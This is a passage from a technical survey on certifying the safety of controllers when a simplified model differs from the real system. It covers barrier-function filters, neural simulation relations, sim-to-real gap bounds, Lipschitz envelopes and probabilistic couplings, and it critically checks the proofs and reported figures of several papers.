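A point moving along a line towards a wall at 1 is a counterexample to Lemma 1. Let the true system be ẋ = u and the model ż = a, with b₁(z) = 1 − z, V = (x − z)² and F = u + (x − z). V shrinks at the rate 2V, so every assumption holds. The witness of x is x, the margin is zero and b₂(x) = 1 − x. Lemma 1 implies that b₂ cannot fall at the wall under any input, which would make every input safe, but u = 1 makes b₂ fall there at rate 1.

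The lemma also requires that, for every true state x in the transferred safe set, some available true input u gives a model input F(Π(x), x, u) that satisfies the barrier inequality at Π(x). Lemma 1 then holds for those inputs, and if the margin condition also holds, b₂ is a barrier function. The input condition holds whenever F can produce every model input from some available true input. It can fail when the true system has fewer or weaker actuators than the model, which is common because engineers choose simple models partly for their freedom of movement.

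The mistake doesn't invalidate the safety filter itself. At each moment, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The solution is the input closest to the task controller's proposal that keeps ḃ₂ at or above a lower limit. The filter computes ḃ₂ from the true system's equations and doesn't rely on Lemma 1, so an input that satisfies the constraint at every moment keeps the system safe. The faulty proof leaves open whether such an input always exists.

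### The quadrotor test

Bousias and colleagues test the filter on a simulated quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles. The model is a point that can accelerate in any direction. The true system is a rigid body with position, velocity, orientation and spin. It can push only along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The task controller plans a path around the obstacles and then smooths it, which makes the path cut through some of them.

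With the filter on, the quadrotor leaves the smoothed path near the obstacles and follows it closely elsewhere. Bousias and colleagues plot one flight and report no success rate over repeated trials. The distance to the nearest obstacle stays positive throughout, though it briefly approaches zero when measured to the enlarged obstacles that the barrier uses.

The quadrotor test is presented as evidence for the margin φ, but the margin plays no part in it. The witness of a quadrotor state is the point with the same position and velocity, so V = 0 and φ(V) = 0 at all times. The reserve in the plot comes from the enlarged obstacles. The test shows that a barrier designed for a moving point can work on a quadrotor, but it does not test how the margin handles a real mismatch.

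The extra condition on inputs also fails for some quadrotor states. The filter's constraint contains the thrust but not the torques, because the torques affect only the spin, and b₂ doesn't depend on the spin. Suppose the quadrotor is level and flying straight towards an obstacle centred at its own height, and b₂ has just reached zero. Thrust acts straight up, at a right angle to the direction of the obstacle, so it can't change ḃ₂, which is negative. The quadratic program then has no solution. To avoid this, the quadrotor would have had to start tilting earlier, but the filter has no term that makes it do so.

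The filter evaluates the true equations of motion at every step, so the method needs the true dynamics in closed form. The linear constructions of Girard and Pappas also need them, but the cart calculation needs only the model's equations and a bound on the error. Bousias and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is constructing simulation functions and interfaces, and they suggest learning both from data.

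### Training the relation and the interface

In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already trained networks for both. They say earlier methods for relating two given systems covered only linear or polynomial dynamics and needed the systems' equations. Their method needs a black box for each system that returns the next state for any state and input, and Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the next state and the output can change for a given change in state or input.

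One network, K, is the interface. The other, V, is a classifier that takes a true state and a model state and returns a number between 0 and 1. A pair of states counts as related if V ≥ 0.5 and the states' outputs are within ε of each other. A high value therefore means a good match, unlike with an ordinary simulation function. Nadali and colleagues found ordinary simulation functions numerically unstable to train.

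The training points form a grid over all pairs of states whose outputs are within ε. With safety margins η and γ, the networks must satisfy these conditions on the grid:

- every initial model state has an initial true state with V ≥ 0.5 + η;
- V ≥ 0.5 + η if the next outputs under K differ by less than ε − γ, and V < 0.5 − η otherwise;
- a pair with V ≥ 0.5 + η leads to a pair whose V is higher by at least η.

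The algorithm trains the two networks in turn, switching every 500 iterations, and stops when the conditions hold.

A check on grid points alone does not cover the states between them. The validity conditions use the Lipschitz constants to extend the check to those states. If neighbouring grid points are a distance g apart, every pair of states is within g/2 of a grid point. If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, it differs from its value at that grid point by at most L_V g/2. Requiring L_V g/2 ≤ η therefore ensures that V ≥ 0.5 throughout the cube around any grid point where V ≥ 0.5 + η. Similar inequalities cover the next outputs, with an allowance of γ, and the next value of V, with an allowance of 2η. Nadali and colleagues prove that if all the conditions hold, the related pairs form an ε-approximate simulation relation, with no separate verification of the networks.

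As published, the conditions contradict each other. In the vehicle study η = 0.3, so a related grid pair has V ≥ 0.8 and its successor must have V ≥ 1.1, but V cannot exceed 1. A smaller η doesn't remove the contradiction. The related grid pair with the highest V must have a successor whose V is at least η higher. In both case studies, V at the grid point nearest to that successor is less than η below the successor's V, so this grid point has a higher V than the supposed maximum.

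The theorem can be repaired by requiring only that the successor has V ≥ 0.5 + η and reducing the allowance from 2η to η. On the reported numbers, the vehicle study easily meets this stricter inequality (0.026 against a limit of 0.3), but the pendulum study narrowly misses it (0.112 against a limit of 0.1).

### What the case studies support

In the vehicle study, the model is a car with three state variables and constant speed, and the true system is a car with five state variables. With ε = 0.02, training took 20 minutes on one graphics card. Nadali and colleagues plot the output error over 1,000 steps while a controller designed for the simpler car steers around an unsafe area. The other study transfers a controller that keeps a single inverted pendulum upright to a simplified double pendulum. With ε = 0.05, training took 12 hours.

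The runs illustrate the method, but the reported figures don't support the formal guarantee. With a grid spacing of 0.002, the simple car's three variables alone need 10 billion grid cells, but the data set has only 50 million points. The pendulum study needs at least 20 million cells but has only 1.5 million points. Most of the state space is therefore further from a training point than the proof allows.

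The vehicle interface also has a reported Lipschitz constant of 0.0000832, so its output can vary by only about 0.001 over the whole state space, while the permitted inputs range from −1 to 1. The true car therefore receives almost the same commands whether the simple car turns left or right. The true car might follow one particular run of the simple car, but it can't follow the simple car under every controller, as the relation requires.

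The condition on initial states is also in the wrong direction for safety. It provides a suitable true starting state for each model starting state, but the designer often can't choose where the real system starts. In that case, every true starting state needs a related model state, as in condition 1 at the beginning of this section.

Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that failure to converge doesn't prove that no relation exists. *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) extends the approach to random dynamics.

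Black-box access is the hardest requirement to meet with a physical system, since nobody can put a real car into millions of chosen states and record what happens next. In practice, the black box will be a detailed simulator. A valid relation then relates the simple model only to the simulator, so the simulator's error relative to the real system has to be bounded separately and added to ε.

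## Bounding the error of a model from measurements

So far the cart came with an error bound of 0.05, and nothing explained where an engineer would get it. The usual approach is to run the model and the system from the same states with the same inputs, record how far apart the next states are, and treat the difference as a disturbance of limited size. If γ(x, u) bounds the difference at every state and input, the system's next state always lies in

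f(x, u) + [−γ(x, u), γ(x, u)],

where f is the model. Any method that can handle a bounded disturbance then gives a certificate that also holds for the system. The difficulty is that measurements exist at finitely many states, while the bound has to hold at all of them.

### From sampled states to every state

*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) calls γ a simulation-gap function. It compares a textbook formula with a detailed physics simulator, which stands in for the real system. The user picks basis functions of the state and input, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, and γ is a weighted sum of them. A linear program chooses the weights to make the largest value of γ over the samples as small as possible, while keeping γ at least as large as the measured gap at every sampled state and input.

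Lipschitz constants extend the bound to the other states, as they did for the neural simulation relations. If every state lies within a distance s of a sampled one, and the true gap changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the fitted sum by at most L₂, then

γ(x, u) = fitted sum at (x, u) + (L₁ + L₂)s

bounds the gap everywhere. The inputs come from a finite list, so they need no such allowance.

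For the cart, suppose an engineer measures the error at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The size of the error is 0.05|x|, so L₁ = 0.05, and s = 0.25. Fitting the constant 0.05 gives a bound of 0.0625 everywhere. Fitting the exact function 0.05|x| gives a bound of 0.05|x| + 0.025, because the function's slope adds to the allowance. The second bound is tighter near the centre but looser at the edge of the lane, where a tight bound matters most for the certificate.

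The first case study is a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator, whose angle must stay in a range 0.2 radians wide. The largest bound on the angle error in one step fell from 0.0172 with s = 0.011 to 0.0076 with s = 0.0056 and 0.0048 with s = 0.0022. A controller designed on the formula alone let the simulated pendulum leave its range, while one designed with the gap function kept it inside, but the two runs started from different states. Sangeerth and colleagues explain that both controllers would have kept the pendulum in range from a state in both their safe regions. The gap function helps by excluding starting states from which the first controller fails.

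The second case study uses the Gazebo simulator, where a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The controller designed from the formula failed again, this time by hitting an obstacle, while the one designed with the gap function succeeded.

### A bound larger than one step of movement

The published bounds are too large to explain these successes. The pendulum may turn at up to 0.5 radians per second and a step lasts 0.005 seconds, so in the model its angle changes by at most 0.0025 radians per step. The published gap function for the angle is never below 0.0075. An error of that size, always in the same direction, would push the pendulum out of its range within 40 steps whatever the controller did. Even with the finest sampling, the Lipschitz term alone is about 0.0027, which is still more than the angle can change in one step. The TurtleBot moves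 at most 0.01 metres per step, while the bound on its position error is about 0.06. No controller can guarantee safety against disturbances this large, so the controllers in the case studies cannot have had the worst-case guarantee the method promises. Sangeerth and colleagues don't explain in detail how they computed those controllers.

The sampling is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Covering the TurtleBot's three state variables with s = 0.0087 takes at least 230 million states, and simulating 441 inputs at each state takes about 100 billion steps. Finishing in the reported 7.3 hours would require almost four million steps per second, which isn't plausible for Gazebo on one desktop computer. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, because the robot's position should hardly matter in empty space, but the proof assumes the full cover.

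A poor choice of basis functions can make the fitted sum needlessly large. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace the sum with a neural network and train it with a limit on its Lipschitz constant. They also allow a continuous range of inputs, so the samples have to cover the inputs as well. Their new test system is a robot with Mecanum wheels, which can drive in any direction without turning. The trained network's bounds on the two position errors were at most 0.11 and 0.08 metres per step. The allowance for unsampled states and inputs added about 0.2 metres to each, mostly because the network's permitted Lipschitz constant was 10. As with the exact fit for the cart, the more flexible function increased the allowance by raising L₂. The total bound is most of the 0.3 metres that the robot can move along each axis per step.

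### Simulators with random behaviour

Real sensors and motors are noisy, and good simulators reproduce the noise. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, ran the 2024 TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from one starting state in a noisy simulation, and 44 runs ended in a collision. Their new gap function bounds the difference between the formula's next state and the simulator's average next state. To estimate that average, they run the simulator 1,000 times at each sampled state and input. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the estimation error: the average of n runs misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most

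(variance) / (nδ²).

A controller designed on the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state. By the rule given earlier for failure-free runs, the collision rate from that state in the simulator is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. It's less clear that modelling the noise made the difference, because the bound on the position error also grew, from about 0.06 metres in the 2024 study to 0.11, and a wider margin would help against any kind of error.

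The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test result because it covers only the average next state, which can be safe even when no individual run is. For example, if gusts push the cart to 1.2 in half the runs and to −1.2 in the other half, its average position is the centre of the lane. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is for the expected trajectory and leave individual trajectories to future work.

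The reported confidence of 95.95% doesn't follow from the reported numbers either. For each position coordinate, the variance bound is 0.007, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, which gives a failure probability of 0.07. The paper reports 0.0028, which is the value for δ = 0.05. With the stated δ, the overall confidence is about 57%. Also, Chebyshev's inequality applies to one sampled pair of state and input at a time, while the gap function requires the estimates at all pairs to be accurate at once.

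All three versions measure the gap between a formula and a simulator, so a certificate for the real robot still needs a separate bound on the simulator's error, as it does with the neural simulation relations.

### Measuring the real machine

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure model error on hardware. One of their robots is a four-legged walker, which they model as a unicycle, a point that moves forward and turns. The walker's internal control loop runs 1,000 times per second and the model updates ten times per second, so one model step covers 100 steps of the robot. For each measurement, they give the robot and the model the same command for one model step and record the distance between the resulting positions and headings. Their error bound Λ is the largest distance among N measurements.

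If the measurements are independent draws from a fixed distribution of states and commands, the formula for failure-free runs applies here too, and no Lipschitz constant is needed. After 299 measurements, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new draw exceeds Λ with probability at most 1%.

The 1% chance of exceeding Λ applies to a single model step. Over a plan of 100 steps, these chances can add up to 100%, and reducing the total to 5% takes about 6,000 measurements. The guarantee also assumes that the plan visits states and commands with the same frequencies as the measurements did. A new controller usually changes those frequencies, and Akella and colleagues expect much of the future work to go into choosing the distribution.

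They next add a random disturbance to every step of the model, drawn uniformly from those no larger than Λ, and test the controller in many simulated runs. They report that controllers which passed also worked on the walker and on a set of small wheeled robots without further tuning. But real model errors often don't cancel out the way random disturbances mostly do. With a steady input of 0.17, for example, the true cart leaves its lane after 14 steps because its error always pushes outwards. When the model has random disturbances within the correct bound of 0.05, fewer than one run in 10,000 leaves the lane in that time. A worst-case analysis with the same bound would have rejected the input, since 0.8 + 0.17 + 0.05 is more than 1.

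Reachset conformance chooses the disturbance set from recorded behaviour and keeps the worst-case analysis. Lützow and Althoff (2026) work on this approach in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*. Huang and colleagues describe the method as learning uncertainty sets for which the model's reachable outputs contain the measured behaviour. The reachable set of the resulting model can then serve as a tube for new plans.

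A valid model must contain all past behaviour, but a model that does so can still be invalid outside the recorded data. If the cart's recorded positions never go beyond 0.6, the largest recorded error is 0.03, and a disturbance set of [−0.03, 0.03] is consistent with every measurement. The widened model then permits inputs up to 0.17, because 0.8 + 0.17 + 0.03 = 1, but the true cart leaves its lane when the input is 0.17.

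Instead of bounding a disturbance, an engineer could measure the gap between whole runs of the model and the true system, then shrink the safe set by the largest gap. This captures how errors build up or fade over time, but the result depends on the inputs used in the test. The true cart and the model settle into motions that differ by about 0.002 when the input alternates between 0.15 and −0.15, but the gap grows to 0.25 when the input stays at 0.15. A margin measured with a controller that alternates the input would therefore be too small for one that holds it steady.

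### Betting on a performance score

Sometimes the engineer needs only an average, such as the crash rate of one robot with one controller under fixed test conditions. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to get a tighter interval for such an average from few real trials, without assuming anything about the simulators' accuracy.

Each trial produces a score y between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. For every candidate value μ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against μ. Before each trial the gambler chooses a stake λ, and the trial multiplies the wealth by

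1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true average, no betting strategy increases the gambler's wealth on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects every candidate for which the wealth reaches 20. The remaining candidates determine an interval that contains the true average with 95% confidence. The 95% guarantee covers all times simultaneously, so the engineer may check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough.

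A gambler betting against the claim that the crash rate is 10% can stake nearly everything on "no crash". Each crash-free trial then multiplies the wealth by almost 1/0.9, so it reaches 20 after about 29 of them, but a single crash wipes out nearly all of it. Staking half as much leaves money to bet after a crash, but reaching 20 then takes 56 crash-free trials. The best stake depends on the true mean and variance of the scores, which the gambler doesn't know. Chen and Weng estimate them from a collection of simulators and shift weight to the simulators that predict the real scores well. Only real trials change the wealth, so a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid.

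The tests covered synthetic data, a humanoid robot following speed commands, and recorded trials of a mobile arm and of a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum. The method's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, but only 32% narrower with at most 30 trials and 10% narrower with at most ten. The tests on recorded trials used collections of artificial score distributions because no simulators of the robots were available, so those results don't show what a good simulator would add.

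The interval is for the average score of the tested robot and controller under the conditions that generated the trials. It does not bound the model's error at a particular state, so it does not provide a disturbance set for certifying a different controller.

### Two systems that fit the same data

In one of Huang and colleagues' test systems, the model describes a car that never slips, while the true car's tyres lose grip in hard turns. The model error is exactly zero until the sideways acceleration reaches about 0.9 times gravity. An engineer who measures only gentle driving will therefore find no error, however many measurements they take.

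The proof of their impossibility result turns this into a general construction. Write z for a pair of state and input and r(z) for the model error. Start with any smooth error function r₀ that fits the data, and suppose that at step τ the plan passes through a point z_τ with no measurement nearby. Let φ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at z_τ and 0 outside a small ball around it, where the ball contains no measurements and no other point of the planned run. For any height a, define two systems with the errors

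r₊ = r₀ + aφ and r₋ = r₀ − aφ,

where the bump acts on one coordinate of the next state that matters for safety.

Both systems produce the same data, so a deterministic certifier returns the same answer for both. They also follow the same path up to step τ. At the next step they are 2a apart, so a tube that contains both must have a radius of at least a. Since the data do not bound a, no finite tube is wide enough for every system that fits the data. A certifier therefore cannot be sound, return a finite tube and allow unrestricted error away from the measurements all at once, a conflict that Huang and colleagues call a trilemma.

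If the error function and its derivatives are bounded, the error can rise only slightly within a small gap in the data, so the necessary width becomes finite but stays above zero. For a system with linear dynamics, the tube's half-width at the end of the plan must be at least *a* times the factor by which later steps multiply a difference between states. Each step of the cart's model multiplies differences by 0.8, so with *a* = 0.05 this minimum shrinks to about 0.026 after three further steps. If each step multiplied them by 1.2, it would grow to about 0.086. For nonlinear systems, the theorem's lower bound is smaller by a correction proportional to *a*².

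### The Lipschitz envelope

To get a finite tube, Huang and colleagues require the user to supply a limit on how quickly the error can change. For each coordinate of the error there is a list of constants L_ℓ, one for each coordinate ℓ of the state and input, such that

|r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ Σ_ℓ L_ℓ |z_ℓ − z′_ℓ|.

Every measurement then limits the error everywhere, though less tightly further away. Let r̃_i be the error measured at z_i and σ the largest possible measurement noise. For a set Z of states and inputs, let D_i(Z) be the largest value of Σ_ℓ L_ℓ |z_ℓ − z_{i,ℓ}| over all z in Z. The error at any point of Z then lies between

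max_i [r̃_i − σ − D_i(Z)] and min_i [r̃_i + σ + D_i(Z)].

This interval is the Lipschitz envelope. It can use measurements from anywhere in the state space, whereas a simulation-gap function needs measurements that cover the space evenly.

Suppose the engineer knows that the cart's error changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and has noise-free measurements of 0 at the centre and 0.025 at x = 0.5. At x = 1, the first measurement allows errors from −0.1 to 0.1 and the second allows −0.025 to 0.075, so the envelope is the second interval. A third measurement of 0.045 at x = 0.9 narrows the envelope at x = 1 to between 0.035 and 0.055, which contains the true error of 0.05. The envelope now shows that the error is small and pushes outwards.

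ForeReach, the certifier built on this envelope, checks a planned sequence of inputs in four steps:

1. Compare all pairs of measured errors. If two of them differ by more than the constants and the noise allow, decline to certify.
2. Combine the current set of possible states with the next planned input. If the result leaves the region where the constants are supposed to hold, decline.
3. Compute the set of next states from the model and add the Lipschitz envelope. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the plan.
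4. Issue a certificate if none of the sets touches an obstacle, and decline otherwise.

The sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes, such as boxes and hexagons, defined by a centre and a list of vectors. In step 3, ForeReach replaces the model with its linear approximation at the centre and adds a bound on the second-order remainder. If the constants and the noise bound are valid, the tube contains the true trajectory by the same kind of induction as before.

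### How ForeReach compared with calibration

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on a simulated point mass with four state variables and on the car with tyre slip, which has six. Supported plans follow a corridor where measurements exist, and unsupported plans enter a region without any. The simplest method they compared it with, global calibration, fits one error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere, much as Akella and colleagues do with Λ.

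On the point mass, global calibration certified every unsupported plan. None of its tubes contained the true trajectory, and half of the certified plans hit an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of the unsupported plans. About 80% left the permitted region in step 2, and the rest failed the obstacle check. It certified 99.8% of the supported plans that were truly safe.

For the car, ForeReach certified 49.0% of the safe supported plans with 25 measurements and 98.3% with 400. More data made global calibration worse on the unsupported plans, where its tubes contained 42.2% of the true trajectories with 25 measurements and only 4.5% with 400. The new measurements all came from the corridor, so they tightened the bound without providing information about the region where the unsupported plans went. The table shows the results for the car with 400 noise-free measurements.

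| Method | Unsupported plans: tube contains the true trajectory | Supported plans: safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% of completed tubes | 98.3% |
| Global calibration | 4.5% | 98.0% |
| Separate calibration for each region | 90.2% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian process, three standard deviations | 10.2% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz reachability method | 100% | 0% |

ForeReach's 100% is based on few cases, since it completed a tube for only about 5% of the unsupported plans. The theorem also predicts 100% when the constants are valid, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The second column is more informative because a sound method can easily be too cautious to certify anything, as the last row shows.

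ForeReach was also tested on plans from a neural network that outputs 20 inputs at a time. It declined 5% of the quarter of plans closest to the data and 96% of the quarter farthest away. With 400 measurements on a fixed grid, it certified 69.5% of the safe plans. Placing the same number of measurements in the regions the network's plans visit raised this to 97.1%.

### A constant that was 32 times too small

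The consistency check in step 1 can reject a constant but not confirm it, because a steep enough bump between the measurements would violate the constant without changing any measured pair.

Huang and colleagues show what happens when the constant is about 32 times too small. The constant passed the check against the measurements, but the tube was too narrow, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. When they added measurement noise, the same constant passed again, but the noise allowance happened to widen the tube enough that ForeReach declined the plan. Even after they halved the constant again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

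Estimating the Lipschitz constant from the data doesn't help. In one test, the model's error was flat at low speeds and rose at higher ones. Three estimators based on the slopes between measured points all returned zero when given measurements from low speeds only.

Simulation-gap functions have the same weakness, because Sangeerth and colleagues estimate their Lipschitz constants from samples. In 2024 they described the result as having "100% correctness guarantees", and in 2026 they called the Lipschitz assumption "not restrictive" because data can provide an estimate. Both claims hold only if the estimated constants are large enough. The risk is smaller with a simulator than with a real robot, because one can sample a simulator densely and leave little space between samples where the gap could rise undetected. But when a wheel hits a kerb or a foot touches the ground, the next state can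 change almost instantly, so a valid Lipschitz constant would have to be very large.

### Where a valid constant can come from

The most direct way to bound the slope of the error is to use known physics with uncertain parameters. Suppose an engineer knows that the cart follows x′ = ρx + u with ρ between 0.75 and 0.85, and the model is x′ = 0.8x + u. The error is then (ρ − 0.8)x, and its slope is at most 0.05 in magnitude, regardless of where the measurements were taken. For more complicated equations, interval methods can bound the slope over a whole region.

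Huang and colleagues tested this with the car. When they computed the constants for all design parameters within 5% of their nominal values, ForeReach certified 99.3% of the safe supported plans. With a range of 20%, the constants were almost three times as large as necessary and the share fell to 87.0%. ForeReach issued no false certificates on unsupported plans. But the test favoured the method because the true parameters were at the centre of each range and the equations had the right form. In the main experiments, they also verified the constants using the true system's equations, which nobody has for a real robot.

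A second option is to learn the error with a neural network and compute a certified Lipschitz bound for the network. This bound applies only to the network, so the engineer still needs an independent bound on the difference between the network and the true error.

A stronger assumption about the form of the error can replace the constant. If the error is an affine function of state and input (a constant plus a linear part), enough measurements in sufficiently varied directions determine it everywhere up to the noise. For the cart, two noise-free measurements at different positions are enough, provided the error doesn't depend on the input. Again, the data can refute the assumption but not confirm it. The car's error, for example, looks affine, and in fact zero, as long as its tyres grip.

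Valid constants help little if the model is poor, because a poor model's error usually varies faster and needs larger constants. When Huang and colleagues gradually degraded the models, the share of safe supported plans that ForeReach certified fell to one half once the point mass model was degraded by about 17% and the car model by only 1.4%.

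## Simulation relations for systems with random behaviour

The relations described so far require that for every step the true system can take, the model can take a related one. When steps are random, these relations ignore how likely each step is. Suppose the true cart leaves its lane with probability 0.1 at each step, but this probability is 0.001 in the learned model. Both systems can stay in the lane or leave it, so each simulates the other. But the probability of staying in the lane for 100 steps is 0.905 in the model and 0.00003 in the true system.

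A simulation relation for a system with random behaviour has to compare whole distributions over next states. If the noise is Gaussian, no finite bound on the disturbance covers it, and comparing next states one at a time fails because each exact position has probability zero. Larsen and Skou compared distributions for finite systems by requiring related states to have equal probabilities of moving into each class of related states, which gives a bisimulation. The one-way simulations of Segala and Lynch use couplings.

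### Coupling two distributions

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs in which the first member follows the first distribution and the second member follows the second.

Suppose the true cart's next position is in the middle cell with probability 0.5, in the right cell with probability 0.4 and outside the lane with probability 0.1. The model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Let the relation pair each true position with every model position at least as far out, so that a true cart outside the lane is related only to a model cart outside the lane.

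| | Model: middle | Model: right | Model: outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: middle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True: right | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| True: outside | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

We fill in the table from the bottom. The true cart's 0.1 outside must be paired with the model's "outside", which leaves 0.1 in that column for the true cart's right cell. The other 0.3 of the right cell is paired with the model's right cell, which has room for 0.1 more from the true cart's middle cell. All the probability now lies on related pairs, so the two distributions count as related. Extending a relation on states to a relation on distributions in this way is called lifting. If the next-step distributions of every related pair are themselves related, then by induction the true cart is never more likely than the model to have left its lane.

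Now let the true probabilities be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The true cart is outside with probability 0.25 and the model cart with probability 0.2, so any coupling pairs a true cart outside with a model cart inside with probability at least 0.05. The exact lifting therefore fails by only 0.05.

### Errors in output and in probability

Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, extended lifting to continuous states and allowed such failures. Their (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic simulation consists of a relation R, an interface and a coupling for each related pair and model input, such that

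1. the coupling of the two starting distributions gives R probability at least 1 − δ;
2. related states have outputs within ε of each other;
3. for every related pair and every model input, the coupling of the two next-state distributions gives R probability at least 1 − δ.

The tolerance ε means the same as it did for deterministic systems. The new number δ is the probability, at each step, that the two systems stop matching.

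As in alternating simulation, the refined controller keeps a model state z alongside the true state x. Here, though, once the true system has moved to x′, the controller draws the next model state z′ from the coupling, conditioned on x′. Taken by itself, the model state therefore moves with exactly the probabilities in the model, so any probability computed on the model applies to it. If the pair leaves R, a recovery controller takes over, and the proof assumes nothing about what happens then.

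### What the true system loses

Suppose the starting states are related. The pair stays in R for N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^N, and for that long the true output is within ε of the model's. The true system can then be unsafe within N steps only if the model leaves the safe set shrunk by ε, or if the match breaks. So

P(true system safe) ≥ P(model stays in the shrunk safe set) − [1 − (1 − δ)^N].

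With δ = 0.001 and N = 100, the loss is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095. Adding the 100 failure probabilities gives the simpler bound of 0.1. If the random draw of the starting state can also fail, the exponent becomes N + 1, as in Haesaert and colleagues' theorem.

Over 1,000 steps the loss is 0.63. A model that is safe with probability 0.9 gives no guarantee after about 2,300 steps, which a controller making ten decisions per second reaches in under four minutes. To keep the loss below 0.01 for an hour at that rate, δ would have to be below three in ten million. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because if the model is always safe and the true cart meets a fatal gust with probability δ at each step, the true cart's safety probability is exactly (1 − δ)^N.

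A larger ε allows a smaller δ, because fewer random deviations break the match. Haesaert and colleagues show this trade-off for a building with two heated zones, using a model that leaves out the noise and the outdoor temperature. They chose ε = 0.16 degrees and δ = 0.073. Both temperatures have to reach the range from 20.5 to 21 degrees and stay there, and taking ε off each end narrows this range from 0.5 to 0.18 degrees. In one simulated run of 200 steps, the error exceeded ε four times, while the chosen δ gives an expected number of at most 15. The equations suggest about five, since the noise exceeds 0.16 degrees on about 2.5% of steps. Treating the noise as equally strong in every direction gives the chosen δ.

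The run continued after the four failures because the controller reset the model state each time, but the theorem doesn't cover resets. With δ = 0.073, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of 200 matched steps is less than one in a million, so the claim that the building meets its specification "with a high confidence" depends on the simulation.

### Subtracting δ in the dynamic programme

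Engineers usually compute the best controller on the model by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. For the task of reaching a goal, let V_k(z) be the highest probability of getting there from z within k steps, with V_k = 1 at the goal and V₀ = 0 elsewhere. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, subtract δ at every step and cut off negative values:

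V_{k+1}(z) = max(0, max_a E[V_k(z′)] − δ),

where a is the model's input and E the average over its next state. If the match holds, the true system continues from a state related to z′, where it can succeed with probability at least V_k(z′). If the match fails, the true system may have no chance left. Since V_k is never above 1, this costs at most δ. The tolerance ε enters through the goal, which shrinks, and the obstacles, which grow.

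Suppose the model reaches the goal with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run the value satisfies v = 0.2 + 0.8v − δ, so v = 1 − 5δ, which is 0.995 for δ = 0.001. Haesaert and Soudjani prove that subtracting δ in this way lowers the value by at most δ times the average time to reach the goal, which is five steps in this example. The earlier formula gives a weaker guarantee, which peaks at about 0.97 after 24 steps and then falls to zero, because it keeps subtracting δ after the goal has been reached.

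Pure safety has no such end point. For a model that is always safe, subtracting δ = 0.001 per step lowers the guaranteed probability of safety to 0.9 after 100 steps and to 0 after 1,000, where the product formula still gives 0.37. Guaranteeing safety over long runs therefore requires either a very small δ or a relation that never breaks.

### One relation for every parameter

The refined controller draws each model state from a coupling that depends on the true system's distribution, which is not known exactly when the model is learned. Let the true cart follow x′ = 0.8x + u + θ + w, where w is random noise and θ is a constant error of at most 0.05 that the model leaves out. The controller observes only the sum θ + w, so it cannot determine w exactly. If θ were known, the controller could compute w after each step and feed the same noise to the model, and the gap between the cart and the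 model would stay within 0.25, with δ = 0.

*Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues, 2022) weakens the coupling so that one controller works for every θ in a given set. Its sub-probability coupling must cover only 1 − δ of the probability. The coupling assigns probability only to related pairs of states, and its marginals never give a set of states more probability than the corresponding distributions do. The coupling may depend on θ, but the interface and the rule for updating the model state may not. The rule is valid if, for every θ, it gives each set of pairs at least as much probability as the coupling does.

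For systems like this cart, the rule is to copy the true state: z′ = x′. The outputs are then identical, so ε = 0, and the whole model error goes into δ. Measure θ in standard deviations of the noise. The model expects noise centred on zero, while the controller sees noise centred on θ. The two bell curves share an area of 2Φ(−|θ|/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so

δ = 1 − 2Φ(−|θ|/2) for the largest |θ| in the set.

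Accounting for a constant error in this way greatly weakens the guarantee. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.05 is half a standard deviation and δ is 0.20. Even for a model that is always safe, the product formula then guarantees a safety probability of only 0.11 after ten steps. For δ = 0.001, the error must be below 1/400 of the noise's standard deviation. Less noise makes the guarantee worse, because the same error is then larger relative to the noise.

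In nonlinear systems θ stands for the difference between the next states that the true and the nominal parameters predict, so δ varies with state and input. Schön and colleagues tested both cases in simulation:

- In a linear system with two state variables, the controller has to reach one rectangle without entering another. Each component of θ lies between −0.09 and 0.09. They report δ = 0.051, and ε = 0.95 from dividing the states into cells.
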